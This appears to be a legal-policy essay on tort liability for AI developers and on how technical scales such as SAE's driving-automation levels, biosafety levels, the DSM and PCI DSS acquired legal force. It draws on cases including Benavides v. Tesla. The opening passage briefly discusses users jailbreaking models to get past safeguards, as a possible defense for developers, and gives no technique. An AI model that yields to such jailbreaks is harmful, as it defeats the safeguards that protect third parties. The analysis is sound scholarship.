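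Finally, the developer would blame the criminal, since a third party's act can break the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will raise this defense when users jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The paper argues that the defense should cover only sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a company could benefit from weak protections. American courts are also reluctant to excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that very crime. The High cybersecurity rating helps the worker here because it describes the danger that hurt her.

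Her injury also matters because section 324A would not apply if the attack had only caused the plant to lose sales, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) claims that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through American tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It relies on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a companion document suggesting that developers make a plan to halt work on a system that poses unacceptable risk. The paper argues that a company without such a plan breaches its duty of care and would be liable for any resulting damage. It cites the tug case to show that courts can demand reasonable measures even if most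 companies don't take them.

The case supports only the narrower conclusion that an industry cannot use its own lax practices as a complete defense, and that the court decides what is reasonable. No voluntary standard played a part in it. Hand even set aside a statute about ships' radios because it required transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for getting news. NIST's advice may be persuasive, but NIST also tells companies to apply its framework as best suits their needs, which makes a breach hard to identify. A claimant would also have to show that a plan to halt would have prevented the harm.

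Kierans and colleagues also say that AI companies have committed to following NIST standards. The 2023 White House commitments they cite are weaker, since they name NIST's framework as an example of a forum for developing shared standards. Elsewhere in the paper, Kierans and colleagues correctly acknowledge that voluntary standards are "not automatically binding" and that courts use them to evaluate negligence claims. A voluntary standard can help prove a case, but unlike a statute it doesn't require anything by itself.

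*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing tort law can handle AI agents with targeted changes, and that scholars exaggerate how different AI is from ordinary products. Courts already deal with uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law generally imposes strict liability for such defects, so a developer that had followed every safety standard could still be held liable.

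Both papers hold that courts don't need an entirely new kind of law, but they differ about causation. Kierans and colleagues warn that claimants will face insurmountable gaps in the evidence unless developers document their work thoroughly. Herbosch argues persuasively that the legal concepts exist, but they can't replace missing evidence. In the bottling plant case, the monitoring system that the developer left out might have produced the logs the worker needs.

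### Would liability reward vague promises?

If a court can use a framework against the company that wrote it, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "we will suspend suspicious accounts within a day" with "we will take appropriate measures". A careful company that publishes details then looks worse in court than one that publishes almost nothing. This objection is serious, and strongest for claims based on undertakings or misrepresentation, which depend heavily on what the company said.

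Vague drafting protects a developer less against the other arguments. Internal test results can still show that the developer knew about a danger. A claimant can also still point to a competitor's more careful practice, as Hand did with the one company that supplied radios. And a developer that promised only "appropriate measures" has little to show a jury to prove that it took care. A more worrying response would be to stop testing for dangers. The "should have known" rule discourages that, though a claimant may struggle to prove what the missing tests would have found.

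The law can also reward precision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving participating developers a safe harbor from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Under a milder version, courts would presume that these developers took reasonable care unless claimants proved otherwise. The presumption seems better because it would let the injured worker prove that the developer had skipped the monitoring, whereas a full safe harbor would leave her with no negligence claim against it.

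### England and the European Union

English courts may give professional practice more weight than Hand did. Under the *Bolam* test, a professional who follows a practice that a responsible body of peers accepts is generally not negligent, although a court can reject a practice that has no logical basis. It is uncertain whether the test would cover AI developers. When a claim rests on an undertaking, English judges ask whether the defendant "assumed responsibility" toward the claimant. That would be hard to show if the claimant had never dealt with the developer or relied on its framework.

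National law still largely governs negligence in the EU. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants obtain documents about high-risk systems, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability for defects, so a claimant would use a developer's framework mainly to show how much safety the public was entitled to expect.

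## How the levels of driving automation entered law and the courtroom

Cars provide a longer record than AI models of what happens when lawmakers adopt a private technical scale. In 2014 SAE International, an association of engineers, published a standard called J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels by how much of the driving the software does. Several legislatures and regulators have since adopted these levels or similar categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their grades for AI agents from the SAE levels.

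### Six levels and two jobs

The most recent edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases a system's level mainly on who does two jobs. One is the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and signaling. This task does not include choosing a destination.

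The other job is the "fallback". When a system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for, someone or something has to keep driving or stop the car in a way that reduces the risk of a crash.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
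| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for the law. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed but can't recognize everything on the road, so the driver has to watch throughout. A Level 3 system also monitors the road, so the person in the driver's seat can stop supervising but must take over when the system issues a request. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE also expects the person to notice obvious faults, such as a broken suspension, without a request.

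A level of driving automation describes how the designer expects the person and the system to share the driving, regardless of what they actually do. If someone using a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and that person is still expected to take over.

Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, because, SAE International explains, no complete set of tests could verify the level. A system designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even during road tests in which a person has to supervise it constantly. AI developers' safety frameworks also rely on developers to classify their own systems.

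### "Technical rather than legal"

SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a two-page summary of its 2014 standard, J3016, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". SAE kept nearly the same wording in 2021 and added that J3016 imposes no requirements. Failing to meet the definition of Level 4, for example, doesn't imply that a feature is unsafe or breaks a rule. SAE also avoids the word "control", partly because lawyers use it in several senses.

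But SAE International also wanted lawmakers to use the levels. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) lists clarifying the human driver's role and "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among its purposes, and the 2021 edition has the same list. SAE slides on the website of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also name regulation as one use of the levels.

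These aims are consistent with the disclaimer, because a legislature can use a definition to specify which cars a law covers and still decide for itself who pays for a crash.

The levels are harder to separate from legal duties when they describe a driver's role. At Level 2, SAE International lists the driver's role as supervising the system and intervening as necessary. SAE explains in a note that it is assigning technical roles, not legal ones. But the list looks a lot like a statement of role-responsibility in Hart's sense, and a lawyer could copy it almost unchanged to argue that a driver had neglected a duty.

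The levels also came partly from legal research. SAE took most of them from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had devised them for a report called "Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation", and added a sixth level and more definitions. Given that legal origin, it isn't surprising that lawmakers found the boundaries convenient.

### What the levels do in American law

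California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles, passed before J3016 existed, covers technology that can drive without a person physically controlling or monitoring the vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles later wrote regulations that tied this definition to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company testing a car at those levels needs a permit and takes on duties such as training its test drivers and reporting crashes. The level determines whether these rules apply, but negligence and product liability law still determine who compensates an injured person.

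Since 2017, Nevada's statute has defined an autonomous vehicle as one with a system designed to function at Level 3, 4 or 5 under J3016. Anyone who wants to test one on public roads must first provide $5 million in insurance or other security. This too is a rule about scope, though the security requirement makes a successful claimant more likely to be paid.

Florida went further by treating an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of the traffic code, whether or not anyone is inside, under section 316.85 of its statutes. The statute doesn't use SAE's level numbers, but it defines an automated driving system in nearly the same words as J3016, as one that can perform the entire dynamic driving task. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore changes who the operator is under the traffic code, but it doesn't determine who must compensate an injured pedestrian.

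Until 2019, Florida had the opposite rule, under which the operator was the person who switched the system on. The legislature then reversed the rule, though the meaning of the levels hadn't changed. That is good evidence that a level doesn't determine who the operator is.

Federal regulators use the levels to decide which crashes companies must report. According to Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart*, the US Department of Transportation adopted the levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. In June 2021, NHTSA issued an order that requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if a system at Level 2 or above was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The duty extends to less serious crashes at Levels 3 to 5 than at Level 2, and no similar duty applies to Level 1. A company that files a report may have done nothing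 wrong.

NHTSA's wording makes the levels sound more like rules. SAE defines Level 2 partly by "the expectation" that the driver supervises the system. In a letter asking Tesla for data, NHTSA (2023) defined a Level 2 feature partly by saying that the human driver "must" remain fully engaged. The change matters little in a request for data, but it makes a designer's assumption sound like an order to the driver.

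### Germany and China

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly" and "fully" automated driving, using the Highway Research Institute's terms instead of SAE's numbers. Under section 1a, someone who activates such a system still counts as the driver. Classifying a system in these categories determines part of the driver's duty of care. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended.

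The automation category affects the maximum compensation more than who pays it. A German vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the vehicle causes, whether a person or a computer is driving. The 2017 law kept that rule but doubled the maximum compensation when an automated system causes the harm, to €10 million for deaths and injuries.

In 2021 Germany added rules for vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area, roughly SAE's Level 4. It also created the role of "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone fills this role, must carry insurance that covers the supervisor, and is still strictly liable for injuries. The level of automation determines which vehicles need a technical supervisor, while separate provisions set out what the supervisor,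 keeper and manufacturer must do.

China has its own national standard for driving automation, GB/T 40429-2021, with six levels much like SAE's. In November 2023 four ministries opened a pilot program for cars at Levels 3 and 4, and in December 2025 the government approved the first Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox. The levels determine which cars the program covers, while a separate rule covers compensation. If the automated car's side is liable for more than compulsory insurance covers, the organization using the car in the pilot pays the rest and can then recover money from a manufacturer or software developer that was at fault.

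Shenzhen's 2022 regulation makes a different party pay first. If the car has a driver who was at fault, the driver pays, and if a fully autonomous car has no driver, the owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. A person could therefore use a Level 3 system as its maker intended, reading email while it drove, and still face the first claim for compensation.

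### The legal roles in British law

Britain decided against using SAE's levels for this purpose. A British research project, VENTURER (2018), had reported that industry was adopting the levels widely but UK legislation wasn't using them for its definitions. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission then studied the question for several years and published a joint report in 2022.

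The Commissions found the levels useful as vocabulary but wanted a public authority, not a manufacturer, to decide whether a vehicle could legally drive itself. They also thought the law should require a person at Level 3 to respond only to a clear demand from the vehicle, because someone who is allowed to stop watching the road may not notice a fault. SAE expects people at Level 3 to notice obvious faults unprompted, which would have left those who missed one open to blame.

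Parliament largely followed this advice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally using that feature. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Like SAE's levels, the test takes account of the designer's intention, but it also requires the vehicle to have this ability, and the government must be satisfied that it does.

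The Act then creates three legal roles:

- The **authorised self-driving entity** is the company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. It has to keep the vehicle up to the standard of the self-driving test. Regulators can fine it, and giving them false safety information can be a crime.
- The **user-in-charge** is the person in a position to drive while the feature is on. That person has immunity from prosecution for offenses that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity ends if the vehicle demands a handover and the person doesn't take over in time. It doesn't cover duties such as insuring the vehicle.
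- The **licensed operator** oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge. People riding in the vehicle are just passengers, with no duty to take over. The operator gets no comparable immunity and can lose its license.

These roles concern criminal law and regulation. For compensation, an earlier statute from 2018 makes the vehicle's insurer pay the victim first, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The government planned to bring the full authorization scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it will be some time before anyone knows how well it works.

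Who is liable for a crash at a given level of automation depends on where it happens. Suppose a Level 3 car hits a cyclist while the person in the driver's seat is reading, as the system allows, and no request to take over has appeared. In Germany, the car's keeper is strictly liable. In Shenzhen, the driver pays if the car was at fault. In Britain, if the government had authorized the feature, the insurer would pay and the person in the driver's seat would have immunity for how the car drove.

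### Tesla's Level 2 classification

California's permit rules begin at Level 3, so a company can avoid them by designing a Level 2 system or by calling its system Level 2. In 2020 Tesla began letting selected drivers try software that steered through city streets, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". Tesla told the DMV that this feature kept the car at Level 2 and did not make it autonomous under the state's definition, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never*.

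Tesla had some good evidence that its software needed a driver who was watching. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a letter in which Tesla listed things the software couldn't recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones.

In December 2020 Tesla added, in a letter to a regulator about whether it needed a permit, that even the finished version would stay at Level 2. The company expected no changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT (dynamic driving task) to the system", according to a passage The Deep Dive reproduces. SAE's definitions are about who *performs* that task, but Tesla's lawyer wrote about who is responsible for it.

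Meanwhile Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. California DMV officials asked Tesla about this on a call in March 2021. According to notes released by the California DMV (2021), a Tesla engineer said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality", and that a higher level would require about one or two million miles per driver intervention. The DMV recorded in a follow-up letter that Tesla would seek the appropriate permits if it developed features at Level 3 or higher. Whether the permit rules applied therefore depended on Tesla's own view of its level.

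Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, objected that Tesla was misusing the classification. *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) distinguishes a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes to achieve. Smith accepted that Full Self-Driving was functionally Level 2 but concluded that California's testing rules applied, because the name and the "beta" label showed that Tesla was developing an automated driving system, and selected customers were supervising it on public roads much as test drivers would.

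J3016 supports Smith on one point, that a system designed for Level 4 doesn't become Level 2 just because a test driver is watching it. But the DMV's regulations cited an older edition without this language. Even the newer edition wouldn't have ended the argument, because Tesla's letter described a finished product at Level 2 while its chief executive described one at Level 5. If the level depends on the manufacturer's intent, somebody has to decide which statement expresses it, and SAE provides no test for that.

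Hawkins's *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos* reported that the DMV was reconsidering its decision not to regulate the software. The agency had more success with a case about advertising. It adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports the judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

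The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to fix the problem. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". Tesla then asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, calling it "deeply flawed" (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

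Calling the system Level 2 helped Tesla avoid the permit rules, but it made the advertising much harder to defend. A company can't easily tell a regulator that its cars need constant supervision while telling customers that the cars drive themselves. The advertising case also gave the DMV a way to act without proving what level Tesla intended.

### A Level 2 crash in front of a jury

Tesla's classification also did not fully protect the company in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

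Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so in SAE's terms McGee was still the driver even while he was looking for the phone. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that the car was not defective, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case*. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million in total losses the jury found. It also reports $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the $243 million total.

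The claims that reached the jury concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings. The claimants argued, for example, that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. McGee's failure to watch the road didn't defeat that argument, because a manufacturer can have a duty to guard against carelessness it can foresee. At Level 2, both the driver and the company that designed the system had responsibilities, so the jury could find that both had failed to meet them.

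Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending that summer. In a July filing described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups objected that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument about radios on tugboats, but a court could still decide that it wasn't reasonable to require these features in 2019.

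The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed. Failing that, they want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court based the limit on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million without changing the division of fault.

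The verdict shows that a Level 2 classification is not a complete defense, but it doesn't bind other courts. Juries don't explain their percentages, so nobody can tell how much the classification influenced the 67% of the fault that the jury assigned to McGee.

### Prosecuting the person in the seat

Prosecutors have tended to hold the person in the driver's seat responsible, even when the company intended a much higher level of automation. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Because Uber was developing a driverless taxi, the system would count as Level 4 under the current edition of J3016, even with an operator present.

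US crash investigators found that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause. They also criticized Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address how people's attention drifts when a machine is driving. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

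Vasquez was in the car to watch the road because the system wasn't ready to drive alone. The criminal case depended on that job and on what Vasquez did, not on the level of automation Uber was aiming for. This was a sensible way to identify the operator's duty, but it is harder to explain why only Vasquez, who had the least power over how Uber ran its tests, faced charges.

Prosecutors may have trouble finding anyone to charge when a Level 3 car causes a death. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Widen and Koopman (2023) imagine a car that runs a red light and causes a fatal crash without first asking the person in it to take over. That person was allowed not to watch the road, and a computer can't be imprisoned. British law gives the person, called the user-in-charge, immunity and makes a company answer to regulators.

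### Koopman and Widen's alternative

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, are among the most persistent critics of using J3016 in law. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* makes the basic complaint that a system counts as Level 2 because its manufacturer says a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Some advanced Level 2 systems may look much like a robotaxi in operation. People often presume that the supervisor is to blame for any crash, even if the software was steering.

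The same classification can keep regulators away. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) calls this the "Level 2 loophole" and accuses the industry of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety regulation even though J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard. A related post from that year, since marked obsolete, proposed dropping SAE's levels from regulation, arguing that a manufacturer's intentions don't change the danger when a car veers into oncoming traffic. Under this proposal, regulators would look instead at how people were operating the vehicle and how mature its software was.

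This criticism fits the California permit dispute very well. It fits *Benavides* less well, because the jury did not simply presume that the supervisor was to blame. But the claimants needed more than six years and a federal trial to get that result, and many injured people could not manage such a long case.

Koopman and Widen want legislatures to replace the levels with rules written for the purpose. In Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, the proposed statute would use four modes:

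- **Conventional:** a person drives, perhaps with ordinary assistance.
- **Supervisory:** the computer does much of the driving while a person watches.
- **Autonomous:** the computer drives without relying on a person to watch.
- **Testing:** a person oversees a system that is still under development.

Rules about transitions would set when the main responsibility for avoiding harm passes between the computer and the person. They would also limit when a court could reduce or refuse compensation because the person in the car had been careless. Widen and Koopman fear that without such limits, manufacturers could use the complexity of the handover to avoid compensating people who deserve it.

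Koopman and Widen's other main idea, described in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, is a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court would ask whether the computer drove at least as carefully as an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. If it didn't, the court could find negligence without examining the software for a defect, so the claimant would need much less expert evidence.

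In the Key Largo crash, an attentive person would not have driven through the intersection at 62 miles per hour. If a court treated Autopilot as a Computer Driver, driving through at that speed would by itself be strong evidence of negligence, and it wouldn't matter that Tesla had designed Autopilot to rely on McGee. It would be harder to decide how to divide the blame between the computer and McGee, who was supposed to be watching it.

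The proposal has drawbacks. A company that sold a modest assistance feature with clear warnings and good driver monitoring might still have to pay for mistakes the driver should have caught. Companies might then withdraw features that prevent more crashes than they cause. The human standard may also be too low for a computer whose sensors work in the dark. Somebody would still have to decide which mode a car was in, although a court can examine how a person was using a car more easily than what the manufacturer intended.

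### How much of this is SAE's doing?

SAE has a good defense. In the *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021), Koopman complains that what people say about J3016 is "too often inaccurate, misleading, or just plain incorrect", including in government regulations. SAE can hardly stop a company from calling a car "self-driving", a term that J3016 advises against. It also tried to correct misunderstandings. According to Technology and Society, J3016 tripled in length over its 2016 and 2018 revisions, partly to explain ambiguous cases. SAE also added a statement that the numbers are not a ranking after a critic urged it to, as the critic recounts in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's levels of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*.

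The dates also support SAE, because California was already distinguishing systems by whether they needed human monitoring two years before J3016 appeared, and traffic law had held drivers responsible for their cars for about a century. If SAE had never published its levels, American states would probably still have exempted systems that need a watchful driver, and prosecutors would still have charged the person in the driver's seat. Florida, Germany, Shenzhen and Britain also reached very different rules with similar categories, which suggests that legislatures made the important decisions about liability.

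SAE bears some responsibility for how easily companies could use the levels to stay outside a law. It offered the levels as an answer to questions about the scope of regulation, but let each manufacturer assign its own level and gave outsiders no test to check it. Self-assignment works for a shared vocabulary, where a mistaken label causes confusion, but works badly for a permit rule, because the company that picks the label also decides whether it needs the permit. SAE could have warned regulators to add their own check, and the DMV could have added one without being told. Parliament later did so by requiring the government to satisfy itself that a vehicle can drive safely and legally.

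## Other technical standards that acquired legal force, and some that did not

SAE International's levels of driving automation entered the law even though SAE had called them technical rather than legal, but one example can't show whether technical standards usually do. Lawmakers and courts have also made legal use of laboratory rules, a psychiatric manual, security standards and medical guidelines, but they have largely ignored some other well-known scales.

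### The laboratory levels behind "ASL"

When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, it said it had modeled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, four sets of precautions for laboratories. These range from Level 1, for microbes that don't make healthy people ill, to Level 4, for exotic, life-threatening microbes that spread through the air and have no treatment. The levels appear in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first issued in 1984 and publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

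Biologists also sort the microbes themselves into four risk groups. In the manual's fifth edition, CDC and NIH (2007) explain that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to biosafety levels", because the right precautions also depend on what the laboratory is doing and how skilled its staff are. Anthropic's original safety levels did not clearly separate how dangerous a model is from the precautions it requires.

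CDC describes the current manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", but recognizes that some people may use it as one. In the foreword to the fifth edition, CDC and NIH acknowledged that legislation and regulation had sometimes "overtaken" the manual and made its guidance mandatory.

Funding gave a related document legal force much sooner. In 1976 NIH published guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They specify containment levels for experiments and, in a separate part, the duties of researchers, safety officers and institutions. The grant conditions in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* require an institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research to follow the guidelines in all such projects, including those NIH doesn't fund. NIH can suspend or end its awards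 to an institution that doesn't comply.

A company that took no NIH money could ignore these conditions, but not in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, after residents worried about a planned laboratory for this research, the city set up a review board of mostly laypeople. The board heard 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and recommended rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. The city council made almost all of them law in February 1977. It extended the rules in 1981, mainly to cover private manufacturers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Eight other cities and two states also passed laws on DNA research, according to Cambridge Day.

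The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) requires a laboratory to have a permit and agree to follow the NIH guidelines. Each day of a violation is a separate offense with a $300 fine, so a month-long violation would cost about $9,000. Losing the permit would presumably worry a biotechnology company far more. The city also bans all recombinant DNA work that needs the highest containment level. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*, the city's biosafety committee now also enforces compliance with the CDC's advisory manual.

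Federal regulators gave the manual a weaker role. Their rule on especially dangerous microbes and toxins (eCFR, *Biosafety*) requires laboratories to write a safety plan and use procedures "sufficient to contain" the material. A laboratory "should consider" the manual when writing the plan. A laboratory that followed the manual but let a virus escape could therefore still have broken the rule.

NIH is now trying to replace its guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards in the laboratories it supports. The draft would require institutions to report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, but only certain incidents at level 2, according to NIH (2026). A senior representative would also have to promise in writing that the institution will comply. The biosafety level would affect which incidents an institution has to report, much as SAE's levels affect which crashes a carmaker has to report.

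Under Cambridge's ordinance, the last version of the NIH guidelines stays in force if NIH abolishes them. But the ordinance also counts later "substitutions" as part of the guidelines, so lawyers could argue about whether the new policy replaces the old text.

### The psychiatric manual and its warning

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) sets out criteria for diagnosing mental disorders. In the 2000 edition, the association warned of an "imperfect fit" between a clinical diagnosis and the questions a court has to answer. Courts use the manual despite the warning, and *The DSM in Litigation and Legislation* (2011) reports more than 5,500 citations in court opinions and more than 320 in legislation.

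Judges usually treat the DSM as evidence and make the legal decision themselves. In 1965 a Nevada patient whom doctors had diagnosed as a sociopath argued that the state could commit only people with the psychotic reactions listed in the manual. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected the argument because it doubted that the legislature had ever meant medical classifications to be "the sole guide for judicial commitment".

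Lawyers have also cited the warning itself. A federal court in Hawaii relied on it to admit expert testimony about a condition that wasn't in the manual. In Connecticut, a defendant cited it in a sexual abuse lawsuit where the claimant alleged post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The court answered that the warning concerned criminal guilt, not civil liability, and that testimony about PTSD could help the jury.

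Lawyers can use a new diagnosis in court soon after it is published. In 1978, a jury convicted Charles Heads, a Vietnam veteran who had shot his brother-in-law. The American Psychiatric Association added PTSD to its diagnostic manual in 1980. Heads's lawyer read about the change and used the diagnosis in an insanity defense, and a second jury acquitted Heads in 1981. The diagnosis supported a claim that he lacked what Hart called capacity-responsibility, but the jury still had to decide whether the disorder had deprived him of it.

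Legislatures have been more willing than courts to treat the DSM as decisive. In Louisiana, a worker could get compensation for a mental injury only if the diagnosis met the criteria in the current DSM. Those criteria therefore helped determine who got paid, although they didn't cover what employers owe their workers.

A law that borrows a private organization's definition has a problem when the organization revises it. In 2010 an Arizona insurance law defined autism as any of three disorders "as defined in the most recent edition" of the DSM. The American Psychiatric Association merged those disorders into a single diagnosis in 2013, so the newest edition no longer defined the three that the law listed. One Kentucky law avoided this by naming the fourth edition, but that tied it to a definition psychiatrists would later abandon. An AI law that referred to a developer's "current" tiers would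 run into the same problem much sooner, because developers revise their frameworks far more often.

### One security standard in three states

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security requirements for businesses that handle card data. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, released the first version in 2004, according to IBM. Shops' contracts for accepting cards required them to follow the standard, so it had legal force between the parties before any legislature acted on it. If a requirement conflicts with local law, the law applies, according to a clause reproduced in EdrawMind's *PCI DSS (Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard) Mind Map*.

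Minnesota acted first, in 2007, with a law that matched some of the standard's rules on storage without naming it. The Minnesota Legislature's *Access Devices; Breach of Security* prohibits businesses from keeping certain card data, such as the security code, after a sale has gone through. A business that breaks the law and suffers a data breach must reimburse banks for costs such as issuing new cards. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, a federal judge let banks pursue claims under this law and in negligence, according to vLex's *Issuer Banks’ Claims In Target Data Breach Litigation Survive Motion To Dismiss*.

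Nevada adopted the whole standard in 2009. Its statute, *Security and Privacy of Personal Information*, requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version. A business that complies isn't liable for damages from a breach unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it. Since 2021, breaking the rule has also counted as a deceptive trade practice.

In *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009), the law firm InfoLawGroup wrote that Nevada had given the PCI standard "the force of law", but noted a drafting problem. The law required businesses to comply by the date set by the standard or the council that maintains it, but neither set a date, and each card company chose its own.

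Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1149* (2010) lets banks recover the cost of replacing cards after a data breach from negligent card processors and businesses that handle more than six million card transactions a year. It exempts those that had encrypted the data or held a certificate of compliance with PCI DSS from the year before the breach. For the purposes of this exemption, nobody can revoke the certificate after the breach.

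These details could decide a case. Suppose a large retailer passes its assessment in January, switches off an important security control in June to save money, and loses a million card numbers in September. In Washington it would still count as compliant, so the banks couldn't recover under that state's law, though they could try other claims. In Nevada the retailer could claim the legal protection only if it was actually complying, and it probably wasn't.

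Washington's rule is easier to apply, because a court can check the date on a certificate without examining the retailer's whole computer system. But the rule gives a company less reason to be careful for the rest of the year. A law that protected AI developers for having certified safeguards would have the same trade-off, and it might be worse because a model and the ways people attack it can change a lot in a year.

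### Ohio's safe harbor

NIST, the US standards agency, published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for managing security risks. In 2017, a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. Ohio encouraged private businesses to use it with a safe harbor that took effect on November 2, 2018.

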